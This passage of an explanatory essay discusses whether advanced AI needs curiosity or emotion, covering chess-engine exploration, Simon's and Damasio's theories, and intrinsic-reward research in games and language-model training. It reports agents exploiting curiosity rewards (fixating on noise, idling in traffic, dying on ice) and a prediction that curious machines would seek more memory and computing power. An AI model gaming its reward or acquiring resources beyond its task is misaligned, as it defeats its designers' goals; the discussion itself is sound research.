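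The engines also work without the optimism about untried actions that R-MAX relies on. AlphaZero gives an unvisited move the value of a draw. Lc0 instead gives it a value somewhat below that of the position it is played from, because the network has usually directed the search to the better moves first. The bonus can still lead the engine to try a neglected move.

While AlphaZero was learning, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the network's first guesses so that it would try moves it would otherwise have ignored. But in matches it played the move its search had visited most often. For video games, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a related system that chose its actions partly at random, and they reduced the randomness as training went on. In each case people decided how much the machine should explore, and they reduced it when there was less left to learn.

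The bonus is therefore a crude, fixed rule that helps the engine win by favoring less familiar moves. It would be misleading to call this curiosity in the sense of wanting to know, but it isn't a calculation of the value of information either. The rule works well because a careful calculation at every step would use up time that the engine could spend examining moves. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there are many ways to serve the function of curiosity, but it gives less support to their further claim that a superintelligence would most likely do so by calculating what information is worth.

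### Pawns, queens and the will to win

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that dedication and a drive to win matter to human players, but that chess programs win without them. They also say that a player doesn't need a separate drive to protect pawns, and that someone emotionally attached to pawns would probably play worse than someone who protected them only when that helped to win. They think a superintelligence would see an offer to make it feel curious much as a grandmaster would see a suggestion to become sentimental about pawns.

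Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in reply to someone who doubted that an AI could learn to correct its decisions without a drive to satisfy curiosity. He imagines a dialogue in which one speaker insists that a chess program needs a built-in drive not to lose its queen, because protecting the queen is very important and a program that relied on experience might not be motivated enough in an unfamiliar situation. The other speaker answers that if losing the queen is generally bad, the program can learn that from experience or work out the consequences in a particular case. Byrnes thinks the second speaker is obviously right, because AlphaZero plays so well.

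For decades, though, strong chess programs contained something like what the first speaker wants. Stockfish's handwritten formula gave it points for a queen and fewer for a pawn. The program would still give up its queen for a checkmate its search had found, but when the consequences lay beyond its search, it relied on the points. They made up for limited foresight, as a curiosity drive can in an animal. Once neural networks could judge whole positions better, the developers no longer needed fixed points for each piece. Stockfish 15.1 also stopped using the value of a pawn as its unit, and a score of +1 now stands for a particular likelihood of winning.

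This history fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that a capable mind would replace a drive with something more accurate. But the change was made by Stockfish's developers, not by Stockfish, because they wanted the program to win more games. A machine that valued its queen for its own sake, and could edit its own code, would have had a reason to keep the queen's point value.

Programmers can also give a chess engine something that works like an emotion. *Ailed* (Resendez Prado, 2026) proposes an engine with a "psyche", a number between −100 and +100 that the program recalculates after every move from five features of the position. The number changes how the engine plays. It is meant to make the engine's play vary as a person's does, as when a grandmaster short of time blunders, rather than to make the engine stronger.

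### Where chess is unlike the world

Chess engines know the rules and can simulate the game perfectly, so they can see the result of any move without playing it. They make all their discoveries during a game by computing. A superintelligence that wanted to understand a disease or a distant star would have to run experiments or build instruments, and would often learn things it could not have worked out by thinking alone. The bonus in AlphaZero's search divides up thinking time, which is only one part of what curiosity does for an animal.

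Schrittwieser and colleagues removed some of this advantage with a system called MuZero. It searches using a model of the game learned from experience instead of the rules, although it still receives the legal moves for the current position. It matched AlphaZero at chess and did slightly better at Go. They also trained it separately on each of 57 Atari games, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of them.

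On one of those games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored zero, the same as random play, while human testers averaged about 4,750 points. On another, *Venture*, it averaged less than one point, and the humans scored nearly 1,200. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. The bonus for neglected moves probably couldn't help much, because it sends the search to outcomes the model can already predict, and a model that has never encountered a reward is unlikely to predict one. MuZero could therefore be superhuman at chess and still fail to explore a game where rewards are rare.

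Chess also has a fixed goal that everyone can check. Each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and the designers specify how the program ranks these results. Nobody knows how to write a goal into a general AI that precisely. Stockfish also doesn't show how likely training is to give such a system an unintended curiosity drive, because people built Stockfish's search by hand and trained its network only to judge positions.

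Researchers also designed the exploration in all these engines. They tried out ideas and kept the ones that worked, including the bonus, the noise during training and the rule for unvisited moves. Some of them were presumably curious. The engines show that a machine can use an emotionless search rule to play better than any human, but they don't show that a machine without curiosity would have invented the rule.

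### Many goals and too little attention

Chess engines deal with one problem at a time, while an animal may have to find food, avoid predators and look after its young in the same afternoon. Several researchers have argued that any mind that has to juggle several needs like this requires something like emotion.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made an early version of this argument in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and pursued only one motive at a time. Simon assumed that the brain can attend to only a few things at once. He thought this limit was hard to avoid, because parts of a mind that depend heavily on one another need a coordinator, which has to handle things in sequence. If he was right, even a superintelligence running a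 vast number of processes in parallel might have a bottleneck.

Simon thought that having many goals didn't by itself require emotion. A mind can put its goals in a queue, give each a share of its time, or look for actions that satisfy several at once. The chess programs he and his colleagues had written already took into account the safety of the pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. A mind also needs rules for when to stop working on something, and Simon listed four. It can stop when it reaches the goal, when it has a good enough result, when it has spent a set amount of time, or when everything it planned to try has failed. He called the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but both are ordinary conditions in a computer program.

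Because a queue fails when something can't wait, Simon concluded that a mind in an unpredictable world needs an interrupt system with two parts. One part keeps watch while the mind works on something else, and the other can set that work aside when an urgent need appears. The need might arise from a sign of danger such as a loud noise, a bodily shortage such as thirst, or a memory that brings on anxiety. Simon identified this system with emotion. He noted that people become less emotional about a task as they master it. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled rider can do both.

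Simon's theory covers only part of what people mean by emotion. He said it probably doesn't explain the intense emotion someone may feel while listening to music. He largely set feelings aside, and supposed that they come from the body's arousal after an interruption, so they don't cause the interruption.

Sloman and Croucher (1981) developed the idea in *Why robots will have emotions*. The paper describes emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact, for example when the frustration of one motive disturbs the pursuit of another. According to Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, the paper argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that let one process interrupt another, and that these mechanisms make emotional states possible as a side effect. Many readers took the title to mean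 that intelligent robots need emotions, which Sloman says is a misreading. A robot could need the interrupt mechanisms without needing the disturbances they sometimes cause.

Sloman also thinks people mean different things when they claim that intelligence requires emotion. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim is true but trivial, because nothing can choose without preferring one option to another. If it means one part of a mind disrupting another, the claim is false, because such disruptions often interfere with sensible decisions.

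### Damasio's patients

The best-known evidence that reasoning needs emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of people with frontal lobe damage. Monbiot (1996), in *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio*, describes patients who remained polite, alert and witty but seemed to have lost their emotions, and could no longer make good or timely decisions. They could spend hours choosing which of two doors to go through. Damasio proposed that every decision involves so many options that people need a way to cut deliberation short, and that emotion provides one.

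These cases are weak evidence that good judgment requires emotion, because the damage may have affected something that both depend on. *Damasio's Error* (2009) makes this point with a car whose damaged battery stops the horn from working and the car from starting, even though a car doesn't need a working horn to start. Sloman makes the same objection.

Damasio's group tried to show a more direct connection with the Iowa Gambling Task, which they introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more on each card but lose money overall because of occasional large penalties, while the other two pay less but come out ahead. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, but patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, tended to stay with the worse ones. In a later experiment, healthy players, unlike the patients,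 began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, sometimes before they could explain what was wrong with it. Damasio took this to mean that bodily signals guide choices before conscious reasoning does.

Critics proposed simpler explanations. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that those choosing well usually knew which decks were better, so this knowledge could have guided them. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the bad decks look best at first because their penalties come later. When they rearranged the cards to remove this early appeal, patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may have had trouble abandoning a first impression.

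The patient at the two doors seems to lack a way to stop deliberating, which every limited mind needs. But a chess engine has a time limit. When the time runs out, it plays the best move it has found, which is what Simon meant by impatience.

### Designing machines with drives

Some researchers have proposed building emotion or drives into machines because they expect intelligence to need them. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that people who build intelligent robots should combine emotion with perception and reasoning from the start, because the brain doesn't keep them neatly apart (MindBlog, *Do intelligent robots need emotion?*, 2017). In one of his examples, a car breaks down in the desert. A person's urgency leads to a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018) finds his examples unconvincing, with some reason,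 since an AI that took account of how much water the passengers had left would choose the quick fix too.

Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man have suggested giving robots feelings. They say such robots needn't be dangerous if they could also know about others' feelings, and they offer two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) calls this optimistic and raises the concern that people would be creating a race of slaves.

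The most detailed of these proposals came from Yann LeCun in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, summarises LeCun's paper and quotes his aim of building machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards or fixed programs. In the design, a built-in module measures something like discomfort, and the machine uses a model that predicts the results of actions to choose those that should keep discomfort low. LeCun thinks such machines would have an equivalent of emotions, because they would anticipate good and bad outcomes.

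Later work has concentrated on prediction. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model in the same line of research that learned to predict what happens next in videos. After some training on recordings of robots, it could control a robot arm by choosing the actions whose predicted result best matched a picture of the goal. People supplied the picture each time, so the system could plan without any drives of its own. In this respect it is closer to Stockfish than to an animal. The result doesn't show what a machine would need if nobody set its goals.

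### Pleasure and pain as one way of doing the work

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general claim that minds need emotion by describing how pain might have evolved. They think it began as a simple reflex that pulled a limb away from something harmful, possibly without involving a brain. Later animals developed a central signal that meant roughly "don't do that again", and evolution connected it to the senses for heat and cold. In humans, the signal became tied to predictions, so that just thinking about repeating a painful action feels bad. They regard this as one way to learn from mistakes, but not the most efficient one.

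For contrast, they imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them especially human, and combines them into a single score. It always chooses the action with the highest expected score. When an action turns out worse than expected, it updates its predictions, which changes its plans, without also needing to feel bad about the failure. They offer the example only to show that human minds aren't the only possible kind, and they aren't predicting that the first superintelligence will work this way.

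Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as layers, with human intelligence on top of a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, and they admit that this view may be old-fashioned. Pessoa's point that emotion and reasoning are closely mixed in the brain counts against it. But that doesn't show that every mind must be built that way, so Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion doesn't depend on the layered view.

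The way some AI systems learn poses a more serious difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a system gets a reward signal after it acts, and training strengthens whatever earned the reward. This resembles pleasure and pain in some ways, and developers now use the method to train language models to reason. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the resemblance but doubt that this training leads to a central system of pleasure and pain like the human one. They think an AI might have a messy collection of urges rather than being cold and logical, though the urges would probably be very different from ours.

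Their reply also does little to answer Simon's argument. An AI that chooses by adding up expected scores still has to decide which calculations to run, when to stop them, and when to drop everything for an emergency. Calculating the best answers to those questions also takes time, so the AI needs some fast process to monitor for emergencies and interrupt its calculations, even if some of the interruptions are unnecessary.

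But Simon's argument is about control and doesn't require any feeling. A laptop interrupts its other work when someone presses a key or the battery runs low, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anxious. In *Emotions*, a post in an online discussion, Sloman (1990) says that a machine would need further mechanisms for monitoring itself before it could feel its emotions, and a body or a simulation of one to have the full human range, including nausea. Some philosophers would still use the word "emotion" for a machine that felt nothing. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) argues that a lack of feelings wouldn't be enough to show that a machine had no emotions. On that usage, Simon, Yudkowsky and Soares could all be right, because Simon is describing a job that something must do, and Yudkowsky and Soares are denying that it must be done in the human way.

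The job of curiosity is to notice surprises and decide which ones deserve attention. A mind with limited attention needs a way to do this, because it can't investigate everything and can't safely ignore everything unexpected. A surprise alarm could do it, much as a smoke alarm makes people stop what they are doing and look for a fire. The mind could use such an alarm to serve its other goals without finding surprises interesting, just as people install smoke alarms to protect their homes.

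An AI with such an alarm might also come to enjoy investigating. Sloman thought that a mind with almost no body could, with the right internal organisation, feel excited about a possible deep mathematical discovery and disappointed if the attempt failed. That would be much closer to human curiosity than anything in Stockfish, but his argument implies only that such a mind is possible.

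## Why do engineers build curiosity into learning machines, and does it work?

Engineers build curiosity into learning machines mainly because the reward for a task is often too rare to learn from. If a machine never earns a reward, reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game on which MuZero scored zero. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program pressing buttons at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million. Even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards.

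A designer could add small rewards along the way, such as a point for approaching the key, but someone would have to work these out afresh for every task. The usual alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the machine calculates for itself and adds to the reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The constant *β* sets how much curiosity counts. Unlike the bonus in AlphaZero's search, an intrinsic reward is part of what training teaches the machine to pursue. Intrinsic rewards have worked very well on a few problems, but across a wide range of games they have helped much less than the early successes suggested.

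### What earns the reward

The simplest intrinsic reward pays for reaching situations the machine has seldom been in. If *N(s)* is the number of times it has been in situation *s*, the reward is

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works in a small maze, but in a video game nearly every screen differs a little from every other, so almost all the counts would stay at one. Marc Bellemare and colleagues got round this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) by estimating a "pseudo-count" from a model of how probable each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability *ρ*, and would give it *ρ′* after training on it once more, the pseudo-count is

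$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose seeing the screen once more raises the probability from 2% to 3%. The pseudo-count is then about 1.9, so the machine treats the screen as one it has seen about twice. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196.

Another common reward is prediction error. The machine predicts what will happen next, and the more wrong it is, the more it earns:

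$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = \big\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here *φ* is a summary of the next screen as a list of numbers, and *φ̂* is the machine's prediction of that summary. The choice of summary matters. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted an agent that wouldn't spend its time watching leaves move in the breeze. They trained a network to infer from two successive screens which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves give no clue to the action, so training does not push the network to record them.

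Surprise is closely related to prediction error and is defined as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the machine gave to what happened. The machine gets no reward for an outcome it was certain of, and one bit for the toss of a fair coin.

Information gain pays for a change in the machine's beliefs about how its world works. If *H* measures how uncertain those beliefs are, the reward is

$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = H(\text{beliefs before}) - H(\text{beliefs after})$$

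This separates ignorance that more data can reduce from randomness that will remain. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero once the machine is certain enough about its environment. They consider this important because an intrinsic reward changes the problem the machine is solving, so a bonus that never fades may lead to behaviour that isn't the best for the original task.

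### Schmidhuber's theory

In 1991 Schmidhuber published one design for a curious machine that rewarded prediction error and another that rewarded improvement in prediction. He built his later theory on improvement. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a paper Schmidhuber co-wrote, describe this as a move from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives a version of the reward that, in simplified notation, is

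$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D) - L(\theta_{\text{new}}; D)$$

*D* is a stretch of the machine's experience, *θ*<sub>old</sub> and *θ*<sub>new</sub> are its model before and after learning, and *L* is the model's total surprise on *D*. Both models must be scored on the same data, since otherwise the machine could earn reward just by moving somewhere more predictable.

Suppose the machine watches a light that flashes red, green, red, green a hundred times. At first it can't predict the next colour, so each flash carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 100 bits. Once it learns the pattern, its new model needs only about 10 bits for the same flashes. The reward is the difference, about 90 bits. On a second viewing the old and new models both need 10 bits, so the reward is zero and the machine is, in effect, bored. A light that flashed at random would need 100 bits both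 before and after the machine watched it, so it would also earn no reward.

Schmidhuber's later theory puts the same idea in terms of compression. A machine that can predict most of its experience needs to store only the parts it got wrong, so finding a regularity shortens the record. The reward is the number of bits saved. For example, someone who discovers that all falling objects accelerate at the same rate can replace a long table of measurements with a short formula and a list of small corrections. In the title of a 2010 paper, Schmidhuber describes this as a formal theory of creativity and fun. His later system, PowerPlay, extends the theory to machines that invent their own problems.

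On this theory, a machine's interests depend on what it can learn. Csaky remarks that a human a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. He also expects such a machine to want better sensors, more memory and more computing power whenever these would speed up its learning, and to arrive at mathematics and physics by itself. These are predictions about machines nobody has built, but they give some reason to doubt that a curious AI would be content just to watch.

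The main difficulty with learning progress is the amount of computing needed to measure it. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known feasible way to do so, and Burda and colleagues made a similar complaint a year later. Most of the well-known results therefore come from counts or prediction errors.

### What happened in video games

Pathak and colleagues tried their design on a maze of nine rooms from the shooting game *Doom*, in which the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent always found it and an ordinary learner never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs. The researchers also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except curiosity. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new scenery, and it got about 30% of the way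 through the first level. There it reached a pit that took 15 to 20 exact key presses to jump. The agent never got across, so it had no evidence that there was anything on the other side.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent using pseudo-counts got through 15 rooms in 2016, with a best score of 6,600. Burda and colleagues improved on this with a method called random network distillation. They gave one neural network random weights and never trained it, so it turned each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network learned to predict those numbers from the screens the agent had visited. Its error was small on familiar screens and large on new ones, and the agent received that error as its curiosity reward.

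With this reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points. Without it, the same learner averaged 2,497, about half the human average. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished it. This was the first time a machine had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Burda and colleagues also describe where the method failed. To finish the first level, the player must open two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to pass up easy rewards early on to save keys for them. The curiosity bonus gave the agent too little reason to do this, and it succeeded only by luck. They also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates.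 They suggest that dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so still counted as novel.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments. In about three quarters of the Atari games, an agent with the best-performing kind of summary scored more points than random play, although the score was not used in its training. When two agents trained this way played *Pong* against each other, they learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game software broke down.

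Curious agents succeed at games partly because designers arrange the games so that a player who keeps finding new things also scores points. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns of bricks. In games where novelty and points don't go together, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent can do worse than one that acts at random. The rest of the world isn't designed to reward curiosity in this way, so the results are weaker evidence of how far curiosity would take a machine outside a game.

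Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the progress was due to curiosity in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. Earlier researchers had used different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training, so their scores were hard to compare. Ali Taïga and colleagues gave the same strong learner, Rainbow, several kinds of curiosity bonus and trained each version for the same length of time. They compared these versions with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally takes a random one.

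The bonuses helped a lot on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where three of them averaged close to 5,000 points while ε-greedy did poorly. But they made no visible difference on six other games that researchers regard as hard to explore, and on one of those, *Gravitar*, ε-greedy was ahead. Over the full set of 60 games, the bonuses brought no meaningful gain, because they hurt about as often as they helped. After 50 million frames of training, a pseudo-count bonus had raised the score on *Seaquest* from about 4,900 to 19,200, while random network distillation had cut the score on *Chopper Command* from about 6,400 to 2,100. Neither retuning two of the bonuses on easier games nor training for five times as long changed the conclusion.

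One possible reason is that Rainbow was already good at using rare experiences. It stores its experiences and replays the most instructive ones more often, so it may not need to revisit them in the game. Another is that a bonus distorts the goal. The only method that did better than ε-greedy across the games adds random noise to the agent's network. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, notes that this method still trains the agent to maximize the true score, whereas a curiosity bonus trains it to maximize a substitute.

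Later systems did much better on these games. Go-Explore, which Ali Taïga and colleagues credit with 400,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, keeps a record of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It used novelty rewards, with a controller that learned how much weight to give them in each game based on the points the agent scored. This fits the comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues quite well. Whether a curiosity bonus of fixed strength helps depends on the game, and Agent57 could reduce the bonus when it wasn't helping.

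### The noisy television

The earlier lever example can show a more basic problem with prediction error. Suppose the agent has tried the unknown lever and found that it gives no reward, while the safe lever still gives 0.6. A third lever tosses a fair coin and gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent knows the odds exactly, so it knows that this lever gives 0.5 on average and that it should pull the safe one.

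But suppose the agent also gives itself a bonus of 0.2 for each bit of surprise. The safe lever never surprises it, so that lever's value stays at 0.6. Each coin toss gives one bit of surprise, so the agent values the third lever at 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and will always choose it over the safe one. After a thousand pulls it will have earned about 500 instead of 600, not counting the bonus, and it will have learned nothing, because it already knew everything about the coin.

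An agent rewarded for information gain wouldn't make this mistake. Its first pull of the unknown lever would bring a reward of one bit, because it had thought both results equally likely and then learned which was true. Tossing the coin would bring no reward, because no toss changes what the agent believes about the coin. Rewarding the agent for learning progress would also lead it to choose the lever over the coin.

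Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after Schmidhuber's screen of static. Burda and colleagues tested it in their large-scale study, using a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. An ordinary learner never reached the reward, but a curious one usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still reached the reward consistently.

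The same thing can happen without anyone planning it. When Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation, they compared it with an agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. That agent averaged only 400 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, far below the learner with no bonus. It had settled into going back and forth between two rooms. The game software sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't tell whether its next step would take it through the door, and that unpredictability kept earning it the bonus.

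Counts don't necessarily solve the problem, since a screen of static is new every time. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent playing *Freeway*, in which the player has to cross a busy road. With too large a bonus, the agent stood still and collected rewards for seeing new arrangements of traffic. A slightly smaller bonus stopped this, and the agent then did better than one that explored at random. Similarly, the agent in the lever example goes back to the safe lever if its bonus is less than 0.1 per bit. A designer can find the right rate by trial and error in a game, but this is much harder for a machine that will meet situations nobody has tested.

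Even rewarding information gain can cause trouble in practice. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, placed agents in a small grid world with walls, deadly lava and patches of ice on which they slipped at random. In the simpler of the two systems they tested, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most territory. It also died often, because it kept going back onto the ice to learn the odds of slipping and slid into the lava. It was learning something real about the ice, but its reward didn't weigh that knowledge against the risk of dying. An agent rewarded only for "empowerment", or how much its actions control what happens next, never died, but it never left its starting position. Adding the two rewards gave a better balance of discoveries to deaths.

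### A curious machine can choose to learn less

The lever that tosses a coin wastes the agent's time, but the agent can still learn something else later. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study a choice that the agent can't undo. They ask what the reward favours when a machine pursues it perfectly, not whether a machine manages to learn well from it. This makes their results more relevant to a superintelligence than most work on video games.

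The main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In Inspection mode, the agent learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In Play mode, the display stays on and each button press produces digits and colours, but the machine never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent notices the alarm if it rings in either mode. The display is partly random, and the agent knows in advance exactly how it works.

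Inspecting is the better way to learn, in a sense that Viteri and colleagues make precise. By their definition, one way of acting is at least as informative as another if an agent could use the records from the first, plus some random numbers, to generate the kind of records the second would have given. The generated records must be accurate whichever possible world the agent is in. An agent that inspected can do this easily because it knows the rule behind the display and can toss coins to write down what the display might have shown.

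An agent that played instead of inspecting can't recover the answer that inspecting would have given it. After a million silent steps, its records are the same whether the alarm will never ring or will ring later, so however it answers, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases. Listening for longer doesn't help, because there is always a later step. If the agent inspects with probability *s*, its worst-case error is (1 − *s*)/2, which is zero if it always inspects and one half if it never does.

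Several well-known curiosity rewards nevertheless lead the agent to choose play. With a pseudo-count reward, it does so whenever it adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more, because the dark display always shows the same thing while the active one keeps producing less common observations. With a reward for surprise, it always chooses play if later rewards count for even slightly less than earlier ones. It also chooses play when rewarded for empowerment, since it can influence the digits on a live display but can't influence a dark one. Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in three other objectives, which reward variety in an agent's actions, in the situations it visits or in its skills. They tested each in its own small environment.

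Rewards for changes in belief do better. Viteri and colleagues tested four of them, including information gain, and all four lead the agent to choose inspection in the alarm example, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. But two of the four fail in another example, where the agent can either learn four unknown bits all at once or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth.

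The arithmetic is simplest for the reward that adds up how far every probability moves. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, which is always a total movement of 1, so learning three bits one at a time gives a reward of 3. Learning everything at once moves one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, which gives only 1.875. The agent therefore chooses to learn less, because the reward adds up the movement at each step. Information gain is 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one, so an agent rewarded for information gain correctly chooses the full answer.

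Information gain has a weakness of its own. If the agent values late rewards as much as early ones, both modes of the alarm machine earn it two bits on average, because someone who listens forever will hear any alarm that is going to ring. The agent then has no reason to inspect. Viteri and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability of being the real one, because a strictly more informative way of acting then always has a higher total information gain. The same holds for a related reward based on the squares of the probabilities.

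They also construct a score that works for any set of possible worlds, by directly measuring how well an agent could reproduce the results of experiments it didn't perform. They prove that no algorithm can calculate a score this general in every case. In a numerical test on 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version did better than the squared-probability reward on 18, worse on two and about the same on two. An earlier test had produced no wins, and they don't claim that their score is better in general.

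The result is less clear for Schmidhuber's compression progress. Viteri and colleagues give an example with two buttons in which an agent can earn the maximum reward and still learn less than it could have. The example depends on fixing the agent's language for describing its experience before choosing the possible worlds. It is an open question whether the failure remains when the agent knows what the possible worlds are.

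All these environments are tiny, and Viteri and colleagues designed them to bring out the failures, so they don't show how often a curious machine would go wrong in practice. They do rule out the idea that enough intelligence would fix the problem, because an agent that seeks surprise and is perfectly good at getting it will leave the display on. An agent that wanted information only for its use would inspect if an alarm might upset its plans, and would otherwise have no preference between the modes.

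### Training language models to reason

Engineers have recently added curiosity bonuses to the training of language models. Developers now often teach a model to reason by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct answers. The old difficulty returns, because the model gets no credit for a promising attempt that fails. It also tends to settle on a few lines of reasoning that have worked before and stop trying others.

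*CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising, in the sense that it gave a low probability to the words it produced. An unrestricted bonus of this kind would invite the model to write improbable nonsense, so the method caps it:

$$\text{bonus} \le \frac{|r_{\text{task}}|}{\kappa}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and *κ* is 4, the bonus can't exceed 0.25. If a wrong answer earns 0, its bonus is also 0, however original it is. The cap keeps training focused on the task, but under this scoring the bonus can't help with problems the model never gets right, which are the problems that led engineers to curiosity rewards.

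Other researchers have adapted visit counts. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a small extra network to estimate how often the model has followed similar reasoning before, and rewards the model for less familiar reasoning. In experiments on difficult reasoning problems, this produced more varied reasoning and significantly better results than strong existing methods. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by converting pieces of reasoning into lists of numbers and checking how far apart they are, which requires no additional training.

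Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this curiosity. The bonus in *CDE* measures how unusual the model's own output is, whereas curiosity in Schmidhuber's sense is about predicting how the world will respond. A model might be uncertain how to phrase something it has learned well, and it might state something false with confidence. The objection is fair about what the reward measures, but the method can still be useful. When a mathematics problem has a checkable answer, trying an unusual route may be what gets the model to the solution. A novelty bonus isn't the only way to get a model to explore, though, since Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to try different levers without one.

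Whether a learner needs such a bonus depends on how it learns as well as on the task. The six games in Ali Taïga and colleagues' comparison were labelled hard because an older learner with ε-greedy exploration couldn't do well on them. By the time of the comparison, a better learner with the same simple exploration did as well as the curious agents on all of them except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the bonus still made a large difference. The fact that curiosity rewards help today's machines to learn therefore doesn't mean that a much more capable learner must have a stronger version of the same drive. It might need the drive on fewer problems, and, as the alarm example shows, being better at satisfying the drive wouldn't necessarily make it learn more.

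## Do agents with limited time and computing power need a drive to explore?

The best case for a curiosity drive is that exact planning takes too much computing. Suppose an agent has two levers and doesn't know how often either pays out. To plan perfectly, it has to consider each lever it could pull, each result it might get, what it would then believe, which lever it would pull next, and so on until its last pull. Each pull involves two choices and two possible results, so ten pulls can go about a million different ways, and thirty pulls about a billion billion.

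Levers are an easy case because the order of the results doesn't matter. A planner can count all sequences with the same wins and losses on each lever as one, which leaves only 5,456 possible records after thirty pulls. In most of life, order matters. An agent that can take any of 100 actions, and might see any of ten results after each, faces 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of actions and results within ten steps. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning with incomplete information is, in general, as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

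Every real agent has too little time, memory or computing power to work out the best action exactly, so it needs shortcuts. A reward for finding things out could be one. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms ignore the value of information, and they see curiosity bonuses as a way to partly correct for this. The correction is inexact, because a bonus can reward an agent for watching television static as well as for checking an empty stretch of maze, though only checking the maze narrows its search. But a bonus is still a rough estimate of usefulness, and an agent that can't make a better estimate may do well to follow it.

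### Giving an agent a different goal from one's own

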